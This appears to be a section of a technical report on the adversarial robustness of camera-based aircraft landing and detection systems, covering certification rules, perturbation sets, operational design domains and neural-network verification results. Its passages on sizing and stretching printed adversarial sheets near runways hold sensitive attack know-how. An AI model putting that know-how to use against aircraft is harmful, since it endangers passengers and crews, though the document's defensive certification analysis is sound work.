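Authorities are still developing their response to the jamming and spoofing of satellite navigation. In *EASA-EUROCONTROL joint Action Plan for safe operations during GNSS interference* (Papageorgiou, 2026), EASA's executive director, Florian Guillermet, credits short-term actions such as raising pilot awareness with containing the threat so far, but says more is needed. EASA revised its safety bulletin in July 2026 because jamming and spoofing were becoming more severe and more sophisticated. In September, GAO reported that the FAA had identified these threats but had not finished assessing the risks and how to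 reduce them. The European Commission did not plan to start monitoring the radio spectrum for jamming until 2026, according to BTA, the Bulgarian news agency. Such monitoring can help trace a transmitter, but it would not detect a printed sheet designed to fool a vision system.

The figures don't predict how often anyone would attack a camera. IATA identifies military forces as the largest source of deliberate interference, and one transmitter can affect every aircraft within range, even if its operator has no interest in airliners. The interference that Sweden and its neighbours reported affected 365 airlines. Someone who alters the view of a runway has to choose a place and intend to mislead the aircraft that land there, and far fewer people have that motive. An absence of recorded attacks on aircraft cameras wouldn't prove much today either, because few aircraft depend on neural networks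 to interpret their images, so attackers have little to gain from targeting them.

Cameras could become more attractive targets if they succeed. They would be most useful where somebody is already interfering with GPS, and the distance check is least available in those same places. IATA found that a GPS receiver often needs more than 30 minutes to recover from interference, which is long enough for an aircraft to reach its destination without GPS.

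### The pilot as a safeguard

Much of aviation's success in handling GPS interference depends on the crew. IATA's recommended recovery measures include checking the aircraft's position against radio beacons, inertial sensors and the view outside, confirming it with air traffic control, and switching to a conventional approach. Most of these would also help a crew whose vision system had misread a runway. The sceptic can reasonably rely on the pilot when the system is an advisory landing aid used in clear daylight.

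Relying on the crew is less reasonable when they have little time or can see little. Sathaye and colleagues point out that pilots learn to trust their instruments over their intuition, particularly when they can't see the ground. On the least demanding category of instrument approach, the crew must see the runway by a height of 60 metres or abandon the landing; on the most demanding, that height can be as low as 15 metres. An aircraft on a 3° path at 70 metres per second, a typical approach speed, descends about 3.7 metres each second, so it would take about 16 seconds to reach the ground from 60 metres and 4 seconds from 15 metres.

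An ordinary camera can't see through thick fog either, so it would seldom give guidance in the worst of these conditions. Night is the more likely problem, because a camera may see the runway lights clearly while the crew can't judge the dark ground ahead.

It also matters whether the crew can notice an error. IATA considers spoofing more dangerous than jamming because jamming is usually obvious immediately, whereas a false position can appear without any cockpit warning. Vision systems can fail in the same two ways. A crew will notice if guidance disappears, but may follow guidance that is slightly wrong.

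The pilot is a weak safeguard in traffic detection, even in good conditions, because an attack that hid an aircraft from the detector would give the crew no sign that anything was wrong.

### Aircraft without a pilot, and military aircraft

With no pilot on board, something else has to perform every task on IATA's list. A remote pilot could do some of them but would depend on a data link that an attacker might jam. Automatic checks could do others if they have information from a source independent of the camera. The pilot's view through the window has no simple replacement, because a second camera would record the same altered scene.

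Removing the pilot also lowers the failure rate that authorities will tolerate. Suppose attacks led to undetected wrong guidance once in 10 million flight hours. That rate is a hundred times below the limit for a Major failure, the class Daedalean and the FAA chose for an advisory system, but a hundred times above the limit for a Catastrophic one. Authorities don't apply these limits to deliberate acts, but the comparison shows how a risk that seems negligible with a pilot can become unacceptable without one. Xwing's own aircraft would have exceeded the limit at that rate, because failing to detect another aircraft is Catastrophic when the detector serves an autonomous aircraft.

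The sceptic's case therefore fits the systems EASA is willing to accept now much better than those in its Proposed Issue 03, which covers automation with a remote or absent human user. An authority could leave attacks outside certification for advisory landing aids and still require an assessment before the same network flies the aircraft. It would need to state that requirement explicitly. Otherwise, a developer could cite years of uneventful advisory service as evidence that the network resists attack, even though few people had any reason to attack it.

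Sceptics rely mainly on the absence of a motivated attacker, but military aircraft do face such attackers. These aircraft are outside EASA's rules, though developers are considering whether to adapt the civil methods. *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products*, by de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart of Airbus Defence and Space, includes two hypothetical military systems.

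One system finds a receiving aircraft in camera images during air-to-air refuelling. The "adversarial examples" in its robustness tests are clouds and views in which the refuelling boom hides part of the aircraft, both of which occur without an enemy. The other system identifies military targets from a drone, and de Cacqueray and colleagues expect an enemy to use decoys and infrared jammers against it. They require the system to resist decoys, put decoys in 40% of the images used to test robustness, and recommend adversarial training and verification.

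The target-recognition system is more likely to face an attacker than the refuelling system, but it has the lower assurance level. The refuelling system has level D, while the target-recognition system has level E, the lowest, because its errors have no direct effect on flight safety and a human operator makes the decisions. Its requirement to resist deception comes from the mission. An assessment based on safety severity alone would therefore have missed it, and civil authorities could make a similar mistake if they used assurance levels to decide which vision systems need protection.

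De Cacqueray and colleagues also expect military models to need updates more often than typical civil ones as enemies change their methods, possibly with a new certification each time. Civil authorities have no comparable process for replacing a network's weights when someone discovers a new attack, so an attacker could have years to study the same model.

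## Whether the permitted changes can be stated in operational terms

Anyone who wants aircraft vision systems to withstand worst-case changes has to state which changes count. Under LM-02, EASA asks only for a level of perturbation representative of the operational design domain (ODD). Researchers define the set of permitted changes much more exactly, but in pixel values, so pilots and airport staff cannot tell whether a real event would fall inside it.

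### Pixel norms

A norm expresses the size of a change to an image as a single number. Researchers mostly use these:

- L∞ is the largest change to any one pixel value.
- L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- L0 is the number of values that change at all, by any amount.

The perturbation set then contains every change whose norm is at most a limit ε. Researchers often use L∞ with ε set to 8 levels on the usual scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). The table applies the norms to an image with 786,432 values, the input size of the landing network in EASA's use case.

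| Change | L0 | L∞ | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image brighter by 10% of the full scale | 786,432 | 25.5 | about 22,600 |
| Most harmful pattern of ±8 levels | 786,432 | 8 | about 7,100 |
| Black square of 20 by 20 pixels turned white | 1,200 | 255 | about 8,800 |

A cloud moving off the sun could cause the brightness shift. The shift is more than three times the 8-level limit, yet it may do no harm and would leave the linear detector's score unchanged. The white square is also far outside the limit, although somebody with paint could produce it. L2 is a worse measure here, because it ranks the brightness shift as the largest change in the table. L0 gives the brightness shift and the ±8 pattern the same size.

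Raising ε doesn't solve the problem. A limit of 26 levels would admit the brightness shift, but it would also admit every pattern of ±26 levels. The linear detector, with its margin of 20,000, would then have to withstand a pattern that lowers its score by 26 million. Gilmer and colleagues raise a similar objection about human perception: moving an image sideways by one pixel looks like a subtle change to a person but is a large one in any of these norms. They add that among images equally far from an original, some look almost identical to it and others obviously different.

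*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) describes norm limits as both too strong and too weak. They are too strong because they allow for an attacker who controls every pixel, which someone painting a runway does not. They are too weak because they impose restrictions that real attackers don't face. Someone who had broken into the link between camera and computer could replace the whole image, and would have no reason to stop at 8 levels.

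*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of the field, calls the norm limit a "toy game" that is useful for basic research because it is clear and hard to win. Researchers choose ε small enough that the altered image still shows the same thing as the original, but no single value of ε guarantees this for a landing camera.

An 8-level limit on brightness changes is modest on a clear day, but in haze it can make a runway practically vanish. Haze multiplies the brightness difference between two surfaces by e^(−3d/V), where d is their distance from the camera and V is the visibility. Suppose a runway differs from the grass beside it by 100 levels when seen up close. At 3 km, with a visibility of 5 km, the difference is 16.5 levels. A change that moves each surface 8 levels towards the other reduces this to 0.5 levels, and under this limit the network would still have to find the runway.

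### From metres to pixels

An attacker with a printed sheet works in metres. The standard formula for a camera, which Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, use to recover distances from photographs, is

**size in pixels = f × L / d**

Here L is the object's size, d is its distance and f is the focal length in pixels. A camera with an image 4,096 pixels wide and a 60-degree field of view has an f of about 3,547. On a 3-degree approach, the camera sees a sheet on the ground almost edge-on, which multiplies the sheet's apparent length along the approach by a further sin 3°, or about 0.05.

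| Distance to a 2-metre square on the ground | Width in pixels | Height in pixels | Area in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 km | 2.4 | 0.12 | 0.3 |
| 300 m | 24 | 1.2 | 29 |

At 3 km the sheet is too small in the image to show a pattern. It is two or three pixels wide and about an eighth of a pixel high, so even changing it from black to white would shift those pixels by only about 30 brightness levels. At 300 m it can show a row of light and dark bars, but almost no vertical detail.

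The attacker can compensate for foreshortening by stretching the pattern, as road painters do with letters. To look like a square of 50 by 50 pixels from 300 m, the pattern would have to be about 4 metres wide and 81 metres long. From 3 km, it would have to be 42 metres wide and about 800 metres long, which is on the scale of a construction project. An upright board avoids the foreshortening. A board of 2 by 2 metres covers 19 times as many pixels standing upright as it does lying flat. A limit on area therefore does little to restrict the attacker unless it also specifies the object's orientation.

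Exposure time also matters. If the aircraft's nose is pitching at 2 degrees per second, a 10-millisecond exposure smears the image vertically by 1.2 pixels, the full height of the sheet at 300 m. A 1-millisecond exposure smears it by a tenth as much. Software has an even larger effect. If it shrinks the frame to 512 pixels across before the network receives it, the sheet at 300 m measures 3 by 0.15 pixels, whereas a full-resolution crop around the runway keeps it at 24 by 1.2 pixels.

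A rule written in pixels would apply differently to two aircraft flying over the same sheet on the ground. Writing the rule in metres would require a new calculation for every combination of camera, lens and software, but an airport could at least use a tape measure to check compliance.

### Physical parameters

Instead of using a norm, a rule can define the permitted changes by their physical cause, so that the set contains only images the cause can produce. Elboher and colleagues did this for the brightness and contrast of taxiway images. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses three nested brightness ranges for road vehicles, the narrowest 80–120% of the original and the widest 50–150%, along with ranges of vertical motion blur. Round numbers are good enough for research on methods, but a company seeking certification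 would have to derive its range from measurements of daylight and from how its camera sets exposure.

The camera's own movement is an important disturbance in flight. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, a paper from Joby Aviation and the verification company Safe Intelligence, define a set by changes in the camera's position and orientation. If the scene is flat, a three-by-three matrix gives the new place of every point in the image:

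**H = K (R − t·nᵀ/d) K⁻¹**

K contains the camera's focal length and image centre, R is the rotation, t is the movement, n is the direction perpendicular to the ground, and d is the camera's distance from the ground. An engineer can, for example, let yaw vary between 0 and 1 degree and calculate the range of values each pixel can take.

With the camera in the worked example, a yaw of 1 degree moves the centre of the image by about 62 pixels. Aircraft turn that far on every approach, but no useful pixel-norm limit would include such a change. Moving the camera 10 cm sideways shifts a point 300 m away by about 1.2 pixels. Sets of camera movements like these have very few dimensions, but requirements based on them aren't easy to satisfy. Durand and colleagues could certify only 1% of the test images for a runway-visibility classifier under 1-degree rotations.

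The applicant could justify limits on pose with flight recordings and aircraft performance data, and base the limit on haze on the lowest visibility in which the aircraft may begin the approach. Certification already uses fixed envelopes like these for icing and radio fields, so physical parameters are the easiest option to fit into existing practice.

These sets all depend on a model of how the disturbance forms an image, which is their weakness. Durand and colleagues assume a flat scene in which nothing hides anything else. This is reasonable for runway markings but not for hangars or trees, although a pure rotation does not require a flat scene. A rotated camera would also see scenery beyond the edge of the original picture, which they replace with black by default. Elboher and colleagues used a contrast set that applies one factor to the whole image, but haze reduces contrast more at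 greater distances. With 5 km visibility, surfaces 300 m away keep about 84% of their contrast, while those 3 km away keep about 17%. According to *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025), realistic sensors are hard to model, especially under environmental disturbances.

The set of permitted changes excludes any change that has no model, perhaps a raindrop on the lens. For ordinary flight, engineers can close this gap as they learn more, but an attacker could deliberately choose a change that the set omits.

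### Patches of limited area

A patch set allows any content at all inside a small region and no change elsewhere. In the notation of image editing,

**x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·p**

where x is the original image, p is the attacker's pattern, and m is a mask equal to 1 inside the patch and 0 outside it. The requirement would have to hold for every pattern and for every permitted position and shape of the mask. This corresponds much better to paint or a printed sheet than a norm on the whole image does.

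Shrestha and colleagues tried to define a realistic set of permitted changes for drones that look down on vehicles. They limited a decal to a flat panel on the vehicle's roof, to colours their printer could reproduce, and to detail coarse enough for the camera to record. The pattern had 256 cells along each 2-metre side, but the camera recorded only about 36 pixels across it because each pixel covered 5.6 cm of the scene. Together, the constraints reduced the numbers the computer could adjust from 196,608 to 1,386.

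After printing and scanning a chart of 216 colours, Shrestha and colleagues found that the printable palette was about 46% less colourful than the one they had assumed. Limiting the attack to printable colours made it stronger on three of the six models that label each pixel from a fixed list of classes, and weaker on two of the four object detectors. On every detector, the optimised pattern caused at most 2.6 percentage points more failures than an ordinary decal of the same size. A company therefore can't assume that more realistic colours make a perturbation set less demanding, and it can't know which printer an attacker will use.

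They also photographed printed decals on model vehicles, and none of the decals fooled the network. The test was too small to be reassuring, because its result is compatible with a success rate of up to 13.3%, slightly above the 12.1% they had found in simulation. Of the earlier physical tests they review, one found that patches on and near cars worked against an overhead detector, while another concluded that the real threat may be lower than digital experiments suggest. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) cites work in which differences between cameras strongly affected how reliably a patch worked. None of these experiments involved a runway seen at a shallow angle.

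An airport operator is the most plausible source for a limit on patch area, since its staff know what size of object could lie unnoticed between inspections. But their knowledge is mostly limited to the airport grounds, and a patch could be placed outside them. Shrestha and colleagues cite a study in which a patch in the background, away from the target, suppressed detection. Defining the permitted changes as patches also leaves out attacks that affect the whole image, such as a light shone into the lens.

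### Attacker resources

A third approach is to start with what an attacker could do and work out which images would result. Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by the inputs they are free to produce. The most restricted attackers may make only changes that nobody can notice. Others may change anything as long as the content stays recognisable, and others still may submit any input that looks unsuspicious. The least restricted may submit any input at all.

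For a field near a runway, the natural category is "unsuspicious" changes, which have no obvious size limit. Farmers cover whole fields with plastic film, so even a very large sheet might look normal from the road.

An attacker's budget is easier to turn into numbers. Suppose, using invented figures, that the reference attacker has a van, one night and 200 square metres of printed vinyl. Laid flat, the vinyl covers about 1,460 pixels when the camera is 300 m away and about 15 when it is 3 km away. The requirement would have to hold for every pattern and layout of that much vinyl, wherever the attacker could put it. The budget must also state how much the attacker knows about the network.

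Manufacturers are badly placed to justify a budget of this kind. Police forces and security agencies know more about who attacks aviation and with what equipment, but they may not want to publish what they know. A government could set the same reference attacker for all applicants, which would at least stop each company from choosing a convenient one.

| How the set is defined | Who could justify the limit | What it leaves out |
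|---|---|---|
| Pixel norm | Nobody on operational grounds | Large harmless changes and small painted ones |
| Physical parameters | Applicant, from weather and flight data | Disturbances without a model, and most deliberate patterns |
| Patch of limited area | Airport operator, inside the fence | Projected light, glare and anything larger than the limit |
| Attacker resources | Police or security agencies | Attackers with better equipment or knowledge than the reference |

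### How developers specify an ODD

EASA's wording in LM-02 suggests taking the limits from the ODD as a shortcut. How well that works depends on what developers put into an ODD. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) gives the most careful account of what an ODD should contain. The paper grew out of the joint EUROCAE and SAE committee drafting ED-324.

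Engineers start from the operational domain, which is all the foreseeable conditions in which the product should work. They allocate part of it to each subsystem, and the machine-learning component's part is its operational design domain (ODD). They describe the ODD by parameters, each with a range and sometimes a distribution. The parameters can be environmental (including brightness, contrast and blur for optical sensors), operational (such as altitude or pitch angle) or about the health of the system.

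Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, worked through the process for a system that finds a runway. They began with a cone of permitted approaches:

| Parameter | Range |
|---|---|
| Distance along the track to the aiming point | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
| Vertical path angle | −2.2° to −3.8° |
| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° |
| Yaw | −10° to 10° |
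| Pitch | −8° to 0° |
| Roll | −10° to 10° |

A given object appears about 37 times as wide in the image at one end of this cone as at the other. A single patch size in pixels therefore could not represent a single physical object, even for this one function.

They then added the conditions mentioned earlier for runway detection, such as distinctive markings and a fully visible runway. In terms of images, the ODD was then "the infinite set of all images that could be seen during a landing", which they considered unusable. They also noted that translating weather into image properties such as brightness or contrast needs justification.

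They also restricted the ODD to clear daylight because Google Earth Studio, the program that generated their images, could not simulate bad weather or realistic nights. They later added a flight simulator and could drop the restriction. *LARD 2.0* revises the ODD again because parts of the original, including how it sampled positions in the cone, led to unrealistic landings. Revisions like these are good engineering, but they show that an ODD's limits can reflect what a developer was able to simulate, and an attacker isn't bound by those limits.

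Cappi and colleagues also rank what appears in the image by how much it should matter. The runway's shape and main markings are fundamental. A control tower or tyre marks may help but must not be essential. The colour of nearby vegetation, and the buildings, mountains or water around the airport, should have no effect on detection. They use the ranking to find biases in a model, but it could also define a perturbation set in terms an airport manager would understand. Anything beyond the runway's edges could change, and the output would have to stay the same. That set would include the printed sheet, but also a complete imitation runway in the next field, which might fool a pilot too. The set would therefore still need a limit on the size or content of the changes.

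*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) adds the condition that a description of operating conditions is complete only if it includes every safety-relevant attribute. This condition is hard to meet. EASA sets the objectives but doesn't prescribe tools or methods for finding those attributes.

### Deriving an ODD from data

Experts may overlook conditions, or the ways in which conditions interact. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, therefore build the ODD from recorded operation. Each recorded state x_i gives nearby states x an affinity α_i(x) that is 1 at the recorded state and falls smoothly towards 0 with distance. The combined affinity is

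**α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x))·(1 − α₂(x))·…·(1 − α_N(x))**

and x belongs to the ODD if α(x) reaches a threshold. If two recorded states give a new one affinities of 0.5 and 0.4, its combined affinity is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. The threshold comes from recordings held back for the purpose, so that the method wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share of ordinary states.

Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) tested this method on two collision-avoidance systems whose correct operational design domains (ODDs) they already knew. More than 99% of the test points that the method accepted belonged to the correct ODD. But with the threshold set for a 10% exclusion rate, the method recognised only 59% of the points in the vertical system's ODD and 46% of those in the horizontal system's, because the recordings did not cover large parts of either.

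The result shows where data are dense, not which conditions are safe. An unsafe condition that occurs in the recordings stays inside the ODD, and the method is not guaranteed to exclude a forbidden region unless developers supply examples of it. The evaluation also didn't test what happens when conditions in service differ from those in the recordings, as they would if someone attacked a runway's surroundings. The inputs were a handful of numbers such as altitude and climb rate, so somebody would have to choose parameters that describe the scene before applying the method to camera images.

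### Covering an ODD with many dimensions

Once the parameters are defined, EASA expects tests to cover the whole ODD. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), also from DLR, shows how quickly this becomes difficult. It divides the five variables of a vertical collision-avoidance system into bins, which gives 55,296,000 combinations. Fixing two of the variables, the other aircraft's vertical speed and the previous advisory, leaves 192,000.

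They then removed combinations that could not lead to a collision. Since their own aircraft climbs or descends at no more than 3,200 feet per minute, and the other flies level, a conflict t seconds from now is possible only if the present height difference is at most

**100 ft + (3,200 / 60)·t**

With 10 seconds left, that is about 633 feet. This rule and another that removed aircraft moving apart left 76,416 combinations. An existing simulation dataset with 1.97 million rows covered 2,001 of them, or 2.62%. Nobody had designed those simulations for coverage, so the low figure mainly shows how much a large dataset can miss.

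A landing camera would be harder. The approach cone has six parameters, and brightness, contrast and blur bring the total to nine. Ten bins for each would give a billion combinations. Stefani and colleagues count a bin as covered once a single scenario falls in it, and they call coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety. For images it is far from sufficient, because one bin might contain every picture of every suitable runway taken from a certain position in a certain light, including pictures in which somebody has laid a sheet in the next field.

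### Expected conditions and deliberate ones

Kaakai and colleagues use the term "novelty" for data that lie inside the ODD by every parameter the developer chose, but would lie outside it if the developer had included one more. In their example, an ODD for take-off includes altitude and airspeed but omits air temperature. On a warm day, the model can receive an ordinary-looking combination of altitude and airspeed and give a response that suits different conditions. The researchers warn that monitoring may not detect novelty data in service, because any feature a monitor could recognise would already be among the parameters.

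The printed sheet fits this description well, because it leaves every parameter in range. A developer could add the missing parameter by declaring that the ODD excludes altered scenery. The attack would then formally fall outside the ODD, but the system would have to detect that it had left the ODD, and it cannot reliably detect altered scenery.

An ODD is still useful against an attacker because some of its limits rest on physics. With the camera in the worked example, a flat 2-metre sheet 3 km away cannot fill more than about a third of a pixel. Other limits rest on what people usually do, and an attacker can ignore them. The collision-avoidance study contains both kinds. The aircraft's maximum climb rate is a physical limit, but the study also assumes that the other aircraft's pilot flies level. If that aircraft could also climb or descend at 3,200 feet per minute, the limit at 10 seconds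 would rise from 633 to about 1,167 feet. Stefani and colleagues point out that engineers can redo the calculation for that case.

The two purposes conflict over how to treat probability. Stefani and colleagues would let developers of larger systems drop very unlikely combinations if the authority agrees, which makes sense for weather but not for combinations that somebody might produce deliberately. The ranges in an ODD can therefore serve as a worst-case set, provided nothing within them is excluded, but its probability distributions cannot.

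An ODD alone cannot bound an adversary, because it has no parameter for what the adversary will choose to put in front of the camera. It can supply the viewing conditions under which a separately justified limit on the attacker applies. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, write that a robustness claim must identify the system, the behaviour it has to maintain, the conditions and the criterion for acceptance. For the landing aid, a claim of that form might read:

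*On any approach within the cone, in daylight with at least 5 km visibility, no flat pattern of up to 200 square metres outside the runway shall move the computed touchdown point by more than 100 metres.*

People outside machine learning can understand every term in that sentence. The cone, the daylight and the visibility come from the ODD, and the 100 metres comes from the safety assessment, but nobody in aviation has established responsibility for setting the 200 square metre figure. If police found a 300 square metre sheet near an airport next year, the ODD would be just as accurate, but somebody would have to decide whether aircraft already in service should meet the larger figure.

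## Whether compliance could be shown

If the authorities agreed on the 200 square metre limit and turned the claim about the landing aid into a requirement, the company would have to show that its system complies. It could attack the network and report the results, try to prove compliance with a solver, or estimate a failure rate from many trials. None of these methods can yet support the whole claim for a vision network as large as those used in landing guidance.

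### Searching for failures

A typical attack-based test, called projected gradient descent, uses a copy of the network's weights. The tester starts with a random permitted change to an image, calculates how each pixel affects the error, and shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error. If the resulting change falls outside the perturbation set, the tester replaces it with the nearest permitted change. The tester then repeats these steps from the new image. A successful attack produces an image that anyone can check by running the network on it.

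A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that consists largely of such cases. It uses two small vision transformers, a type of image classifier, and lets every pixel value change by up to 1 level in 255. Its designers discarded most images on which a search of 100 steps, restarted 1,000 times, had found an adversarial example. They also discarded images on which a quick method had already proved the network robust, and kept 100 of the remaining images for each network. Up to 100,000 search steps had typically found no adversarial example on these images, but showing that the networks were robust on them still required a harder proof.

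One entrant in the same competition, SobolBox, samples inputs systematically and refines the worst ones. If it finds no violation, it can report that none exists, but its developer describes that verdict as "high-confidence but unsound". An applicant who relies on a search that found no violation likewise has not proved that none exists.

Attack-based testing is still the easiest way to reject a bad network. For the printed sheet, testers would have to vary the pattern, its position and the aircraft's path together, because a pattern that fails from one viewpoint may work from another. Their report would be useful to an authority if it stated what they knew and how long they searched, because others could then repeat the search with better methods.

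### Proving that no failure exists

A verifier checks a whole set of inputs at once. It starts with the range of values each pixel may take and calculates, layer by layer, the range of each neuron's output. If every value in the final output's range is acceptable, the network's output is acceptable for every input in the set.

Tracking only ranges loses information. Suppose two inputs, a and b, can each vary between −1 and 1. Two neurons both compute max(0, a + b), and the network outputs their difference, which is always zero. A verifier that tracks only ranges finds that each neuron lies between 0 and 2, so it can prove only that the output lies between −2 and 2. It can prove that the output is zero by splitting the problem into two cases. Both neurons give 0 when a + b is negative and a + b otherwise, so their difference is zero in each case.

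Each neuron of this kind can double the number of cases, so a network with 8,000 of them can have up to 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ cases, which is a number more than 2,400 digits long. With good bounds, most neurons don't need to be split, and the leading tools combine tighter bounds with selective splitting. Some methods don't split at all, but their results are less precise. The MLEAP consortium describes this as a trade-off between precision and the size of network a tool can handle.

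For each image, a verifier can prove that the network is robust, find a counterexample, or run out of time. A timeout is not evidence either way, so a certification rule would have to state how to count undecided images.

Verifiers can also be wrong. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one, and some of its benchmarks test the verifiers themselves. An authority would also need evidence that a tool was reliable before accepting its proofs in place of testing.

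Rounding causes a further problem because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round their results. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the organisers used to accept counterexamples that broke the specification's limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another produced an accepted counterexample to it. The 2026 rules require the input to meet the specification exactly, and the organisers run the network in one fixed software environment. The organisers acknowledge that the verdict on a borderline case may still depend on numerical details.

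An aircraft computer may round differently from the one that produced the proof, or store the weights with fewer digits. For the landing aid, the company could allow for small differences by proving a limit of 99 metres instead of 100. It would still have to bound the effect of converting the model for the aircraft computer, or verify the converted model directly.

### The Airbus runway-object classifier

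The taxiing study by Elboher and colleagues shows what verification can achieve on real aviation images. The images came from video that an Airbus project recorded on 400 flights over two years. The researchers cropped greyscale pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, each centred on an object, and reduced them to 32 by 32. The network sorts them into aircraft, vehicle, person or "negative" (no object). It has roughly 8,000 neurons of the kind described above and classified 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly (85.3%). Airbus does not intend to use this version in a product.

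Elboher and colleagues asked whether each correctly classified image would keep its classification under noise in individual pixels, a uniform shift in brightness, or a change in contrast, each up to a set limit. Pixel values appear to run from 0 to 1, so a noise limit of 0.05 is about 13 levels on the 0-to-255 scale. A contrast limit of 0.1 allows a contrast factor from 0.9 to 1.1. Marabou, the verifier they used, handles noise directly. For brightness, they added one input to the network that feeds equally into every pixel. For contrast, they replaced the image input with a single number, the contrast factor. A brightness or contrast query therefore has one input variable, compared with 1,024 for a noise query.

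The table shows selected results. The noise and brightness percentages are based on the 1,097 images whose analysis finished within the time limit, and the contrast percentages are based on all 1,145 images.

| Change | Limit | Proved robust | Counterexample found | No answer | Average time per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.1 | 97.8% | 2.2% | 0% | 80 s |
| Brightness | 0.5 | 87.3% | 12.7% | 0% | 84 s |
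| Contrast | 0.1 | 96.3% | 3.7% | 0% | 19 s |
| Contrast | 0.5 | 73.3% | 26.7% | 0% | 29 s |
| Contrast | 0.9 | 21.0% | 78.7% | 0.3% | 64 s |
| Noise | 0.05 | 21.4% | 29.6% | 49.0% | 315 s |
| Noise | 0.10 | 1.3% | 75.6% | 23.2% | 1,887 s |
| Noise | 0.20 | 0.2% | 99.1% | 0.7% | 77 s |

The network handled moderate changes in brightness and contrast well, but handled noise very badly. Elboher and colleagues find this somewhat reassuring, because outdoor light is hard to predict, whereas engineers can partly reduce sensor noise. That reasoning is fair if nobody is attacking the aircraft, but an attacker who could alter individual pixels would have succeeded on at least three in ten images at the smallest noise limit tested.

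The verifier could not decide almost half the images at that limit. The network would score 70% if an authority counted undecided images as passes and 21% if it counted them as failures. The undecided share is smaller at higher limits, mainly because counterexamples become easier to find. The 77-second average at 0.20 comes from only two images.

The proved share fell to 17.7% when noise up to 0.05 was combined with brightness changes up to 0.1. The researchers had no immediate way to combine contrast changes with noise, because the verifier works with linear operations and contrast multiplies the pixel values.

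They limited each query to 22,500 seconds (6.25 hours) and each image to 80 hours. They needed fewer queries because the permitted sets are nested. If the network withstands noise of 0.10, it must also withstand 0.05, and a counterexample at 0.05 is also one at 0.10. On a grid of noise and brightness limits, the robust combinations therefore form a staircase, and the algorithm only has to check combinations along its edge. For m values of each limit, the number of queries grows in proportion to m instead of m². The verifier ran 13,231 queries for noise and brightness and 3,915 for image contrast. The algorithm deduced the remaining results, which made up 59% of the total for noise and brightness and 62% for contrast.

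This reduces the computation needed to find how much change each image tolerates, but the hardest queries, which limit the size of the network, remain just as hard. The landing network in EASA's use case takes 768 times as many input values as this classifier.

### How large a network verifiers can handle

Later competition benchmarks include much larger networks, but a network's inclusion shows only that someone has posed a verification problem about it. This selection comes from the 2025 competition.

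| Network | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 |
| Collins Aerospace convolutional network | 1.8 million | 1.2 million |
| TinyImageNet classifiers | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Image generator joined to a distance estimator | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 |
| Image generator joined to an aircraft taxiing controller | 203,000 | 4 |

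VGG-16 is the largest vision network on the list. Its verification problems cover changes to anything from one pixel to all 150,528 input values, so "verified VGG-16" could describe results of very different strength. A proof that altering one pixel can't change the network's answer would be of little use against a printed sheet, which alters many pixels at once.

The Collins network has more inputs than EASA's landing network, which shows that the aviation industry is interested in problems of that size. The competition placed both the Collins network and VGG-16 in its extended track, which was for benchmarks that fewer than half the participating teams had voted to include in the regular track.

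In *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023), Durand, Dubois and Moss dismissed formal verifiers as slow and limited to small networks of simple design. The objection about design has weakened, because α,β-CROWN, the winning tool in both 2025 and 2026, supports convolutional networks, transformers and many other architectures. The objection about size still stands. In November 2026, Ladner and colleagues still called neural network verification an open problem. The camera-rotation result for runways, in which 1% of images were certified, also supports this objection.

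Developers can also design networks that are easier to verify, for instance by training them to have tight bounds. One of the two vision transformers in the 2025 benchmark was trained partly this way and classified 62% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 60% for the other, which was not. Both are deliberately shallow and narrow, so neither result indicates how much accuracy a landing network would have to give up.

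### From single images to the whole operating domain

Even proofs for every Airbus test image would cover only those images and their neighbourhoods. Gariel and colleagues write that global robustness, which covers every possible input, would be desirable in a certifiable system but is still being researched.

In practice, the gaps between images are large. As the aircraft approaches, the runway's edge moves across the picture, and after a shift of one pixel, a pixel that showed grass can show concrete. Its value may change by far more than 13 levels, so a proof about one video frame may not cover the next. Adding more frames helps, but they would have to cover the approach cone's six parameters as well as changes in weather and scenery.

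A classifier also cannot be globally robust if that means robust to small changes in every input. If a network can output both "vehicle" and "negative", there must be images between the two where a tiny change switches the output. A domain-wide requirement has to exclude ambiguous images, and somebody has to define which images those are. A network that estimates a position avoids this problem because its output can change gradually and the requirement can limit the change in metres.

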